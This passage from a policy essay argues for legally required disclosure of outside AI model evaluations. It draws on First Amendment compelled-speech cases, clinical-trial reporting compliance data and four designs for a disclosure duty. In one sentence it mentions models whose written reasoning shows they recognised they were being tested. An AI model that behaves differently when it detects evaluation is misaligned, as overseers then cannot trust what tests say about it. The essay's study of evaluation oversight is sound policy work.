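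The best reply is to require testing as well as publication, as Illinois's annual audits will start to do in 2028. A developer then can't avoid a bad result by not testing. *Key Institutional Considerations* also suggests a way to deal with the problem of access. Evaluators would record what they asked for and didn't get, and "insufficient evidence" would be a valid finding. A developer that withheld its documents would then receive a finding that its model couldn't be judged, which is hardly better for sales than a moderately bad result. The paper also proposes that an arbitration authority make binding decisions on disputed requests. Early, exploratory tests could stay private, so that developers could still look for faults without having to publish what they found.

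Another worry is that compulsory reports would reveal dangerous methods or spoil tests. As with voluntary reports, this nearly always justifies withholding details, not results. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) distinguish publishing a test's questions from publishing its procedures. In their model, a question's power to tell good models from bad ones is proportional to 1 − z, where z measures how far developers or their models have been exposed to it. If publication raised z from 0.1 to 0.7 for every question, each would keep only a third of its power, and the variance of the random noise in the score would rise ninefold. These values are invented, and they don't claim to have measured z for any real test, but exposure clearly makes the score less reliable. Publishing the procedures helps, because outsiders can then check how the evaluator produced the score. Esposito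 and Zhang recommend protecting the questions and publishing the procedures, and a law could require both.

Small evaluators may find the paperwork expensive. If a disclosure statement takes five days at $1,000 a day, it adds less than 2% to the cost of a $300,000 audit but 25% to that of a $20,000 test by a university group. A uniform duty could therefore push work towards large consultancies, which have more of the business ties that worry critics. The cost would be lower if evaluators kept good records during the evaluation. The law could also require developers to supply facts they already have, such as the contract terms, dates of access and amount paid. *Key Institutional Considerations* recognises that evaluators range from established firms to one-person consultancies and tries to set minimum obligations that all of them could meet.

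In a consultation that led to a March 2024 report, several trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, told NTIA that standards for outside assessments were less mature than companies' internal ones. Evaluators still disagree about basic matters such as how to score a model that cheats. A law that prescribed a particular benchmark or number of attempts would probably be out of date before anyone enforced it, but a law can require evaluators to describe their methods without telling them which to use. Description matters more when methods are immature, because readers can't assume that two evaluators did the same thing. A harder problem is that any list of required facts will age too. In 2022, few people would have thought to ask whether a model's written reasoning showed that it recognised the test. A statute could set the subjects that evaluators must cover and leave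 a standards body to update the details.

A mandate could also make readers too trusting. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't create justified trust in the most advanced AI, because many important details are rightly confidential and interpreting the rest takes expertise. In experiments, disclosing a conflict of interest has made advisers exaggerate more. These are strong arguments against relying on disclosure alone but weaker arguments for secrecy, since experts also need the facts to correct a misleading claim.

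### What US law allows governments to compel

In the United States, the First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A company could therefore challenge even a useful disclosure law in court. None of the leading cases below is about AI evaluation, but they indicate which disclosure duties would most likely survive a challenge.

The most helpful precedent for a mandate is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer in Ohio had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe other costs. The Supreme Court upheld a state rule that required advertisements to explain this. It held that a state may require advertisers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception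 and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. This test is much easier to meet than those courts apply to most restrictions on speech. In *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington extended the test to purposes other than preventing deception and upheld a rule requiring labels that show which country meat came from.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to apply that easier test to a California law requiring licensed clinics that opposed abortion to tell patients about free or cheap state services, including abortion. The Court reasoned that the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and that abortion was controversial. It held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment. It also rejected a separate notice for unlicensed clinics as unjustified and unduly burdensome. But the majority said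 it wasn't questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

Courts have been stricter when a law makes a company judge itself. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down a requirement that companies state that certain products had not been found "conflict free", meaning free of minerals that financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court saw this as making companies confess moral responsibility for a war. It also read *Zauderer* as applying only to advertising and labels at the point of sale.

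Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California matter more to AI developers based there. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that online businesses write reports on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it held that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and extremism. In both cases, the court thought the law compelled companies to express opinions on contested subjects, and it applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test.

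A duty to state who paid for an evaluation, how many days it lasted and whether the developer could edit the report looks much more like *Zauderer* than either of these. All three are facts a company can look up. A duty to explain how a model might cause a catastrophe requires more judgement and would be easier to attack, although a state could argue that whether a model can help someone build a weapon is a safety matter, unlike a company's views on hate speech. A law is also safer from challenge if it applies when a developer uses a result to promote its product, because *Zauderer* was about an incomplete advertisement.

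### What happened when clinical-trial results became mandatory

Medicine has already tried making the reporting of results compulsory. The 2007 US law that made registration compulsory for many clinical trials also requires results from many of them to be posted on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. People disagreed for years about which trials the law covered. The government clarified this in a rule that took effect in 2017, and the first results under the rule were due in January 2018. Organisations responsible for trials risked fines of more than $10,000 a day if they missed the deadline.

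In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked every trial they could identify whose results were due by September 2019.

| | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Due to report | 4,209 | 100% |
| Reported on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Reported late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not reported | 1,523 | 36.2% |

Compliance had stopped improving in July 2018. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, but their overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported. Organisations that ran many trials did far better than those that ran few. The US government's own trials had the worst record, with 31.4% reported on time. Reports rose sharply as the deadline approached, so the deadline did influence many sponsors.

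DeVito and colleagues found no record that the FDA had collected any fines or taken any other public action to enforce the rule by September 2019. An FDA official told them that the agency aimed to "achieve voluntary compliance with the law without having to resort to legal action".

Enforcement remained light afterwards. The FDA sent its first public notice of noncompliance in April 2021, to the drug company Acceleron Pharma, more than three years after the first results were due. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general examined 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health and found that only about half had met the reporting requirements. That sample is small and covers only publicly funded trials, so it can't show whether overall compliance had improved.

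The mandate did achieve something. Nearly two thirds of the trials had eventually reported results, whereas an earlier study put the figure at 38% before the 2017 rule, though the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the earlier study included some trials that the law didn't cover. The law also made it possible to count the trials that failed to report. ClinicalTrials.gov lists trials whether or not they have results, and sponsors are legally responsible for the accuracy of their entries, so DeVito and colleagues could build a website that names every overdue trial and its sponsor. They think such public checks may help until regulators start to impose fines.

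An AI regulator could follow up on missing reports more easily, because it might supervise 15 developers instead of thousands of hospitals, universities and companies. But it would find it harder to learn which tests had taken place. The patients, doctors and ethics committees involved in a clinical trial all know that it exists, while a private test of a model may be known only to the developer and an evaluator who has agreed to keep it confidential. Without a register of tests, nobody could calculate the share that went unreported, as was done for the 36% figure in clinical trials.

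### Four ways to write the duty

Lawmakers can choose what triggers the duty to disclose, how strict it is and who sees the disclosures. There are four main designs, and a law could combine them.

A **duty on whoever cites a result** would require a developer that publicly claims outsiders tested its model to state the conditions of the test next to the claim. This is the least expensive design and, in the United States, probably the easiest to defend in court. The Federal Trade Commission's advertising guides are a close precedent. They tell companies to disclose payments to endorsers if customers wouldn't expect those payments. *Frontier Lag* proposes that journals reject papers without basic details of the model, which would impose a similar condition on academics. This design would make published claims more honest, but a developer could still hide a bad evaluation by never mentioning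 it.

Under **comply-or-explain**, a developer or evaluator follows a standard or states publicly why it hasn't. Britain has used this approach for the governance of listed companies since the 1990s. It suits a young field because it lets evaluators depart from the standard when they have a good reason. The EU's code of practice applies the principle to one decision by requiring developers that test without outside evaluators to tell the AI Office why. But explanations can become empty. "We withheld this for security reasons" might be true in one report and an excuse in others, and readers couldn't tell which unless someone had the power to check.

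A **full report to a regulator with a public summary** provides that check. The most detailed version, in *Key Institutional Considerations*, would give the developer and an oversight body everything, including confidential material. A hospital that used the model would learn how it performed in the hospital's own setting, and standards bodies would get anonymous figures from many evaluations. The public would get a fixed-format statement of the overall result and the evaluation's scope and limitations. Brundage and colleagues also favour public summaries, but would send full reports to company boards and executives, and to regulators only in some cases. Much depends on who writes the summary and whether the regulator may correct it.

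A **duty above a risk threshold** would spare small developers and harmless products. Most American laws and bills set the threshold by the size of the developer or the power of its models. The FRONTIER AI Act, for example, would require very large frontier developers to undergo an independent assessment every six months. *Key Institutional Considerations* objects that risk depends more on how people use a model. One company might use a model to draft emails while another uses the same model to screen job applicants, and only the second use may need an independent evaluation. That criticism is reasonable for everyday harms, but a threshold based on the model makes more sense for biological weapons, because a dangerous user won't register the use with anyone.

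Legislators could instead require developers to report only alarming findings. Franke and Simons (2023) modelled such a rule for companies in general, with uncertain enforcement. Companies with the worst news disclosed it because they had to, and those with the best news chose to, but those in the middle stayed silent. In AI, the undisclosed results could include those of a model that gives a competent biologist substantial help but falls just short of the official danger level. Readers need to know about such a model because its successor may reach that level. According to *Key Institutional Considerations*, a draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress suggests that the government act only if an evaluation finds an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Whether or not that threshold suits government action, it would be far too high for disclosure.

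| Design | Deals best with | Main weakness | Support or existing use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on whoever cites a result | Misleading claims | Doesn't reach results that nobody cites | Similar rules for endorsements; *Frontier Lag*, for academic papers |
| Comply-or-explain | Unusual evaluations | Empty explanations | EU code, for developers that use no outside evaluator |
| Full report to a regulator, public summary | Confidential or hazardous evidence | The public depends on the regulator | *Key Institutional Considerations*; Brundage and colleagues, in some cases |
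| Duty above a risk threshold | Cost to small organisations | Risks just below the line | FRONTIER AI Act, by developer; *Key Institutional Considerations*, by use |

Governments can also reward disclosure instead of requiring it. Connecticut's pilot scheme, for instance, lets companies use a successful verification as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. But companies that expect to pass are the most likely to apply, so the scheme will reveal little about the others.

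Dranove and Jin cite the political scientist James Q. Wilson's argument that disclosure laws are hard to pass because the benefits are spread thinly over millions of consumers, while the costs fall on a few sellers with good reason to lobby. In AI, those sellers are also some of the richest companies in the world. This favours starting with duties that cost little and are hard to oppose in public, such as stating who paid for a test that the developer advertises.

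Such a start would be worthwhile, but it would not affect the 207 silent developers in the example. The evidence supports going further for the most capable models, by requiring a register of release evaluations, a short public statement on each and a full report to a regulator. The theory suggests that the register would produce much of the benefit, but the clinical trials show that it also needs a regulator willing to act on what it reveals. If the register lists ten completed evaluations and only eight public statements appear by the deadline, the regulator should ask for the other two and fine the developers that refuse.
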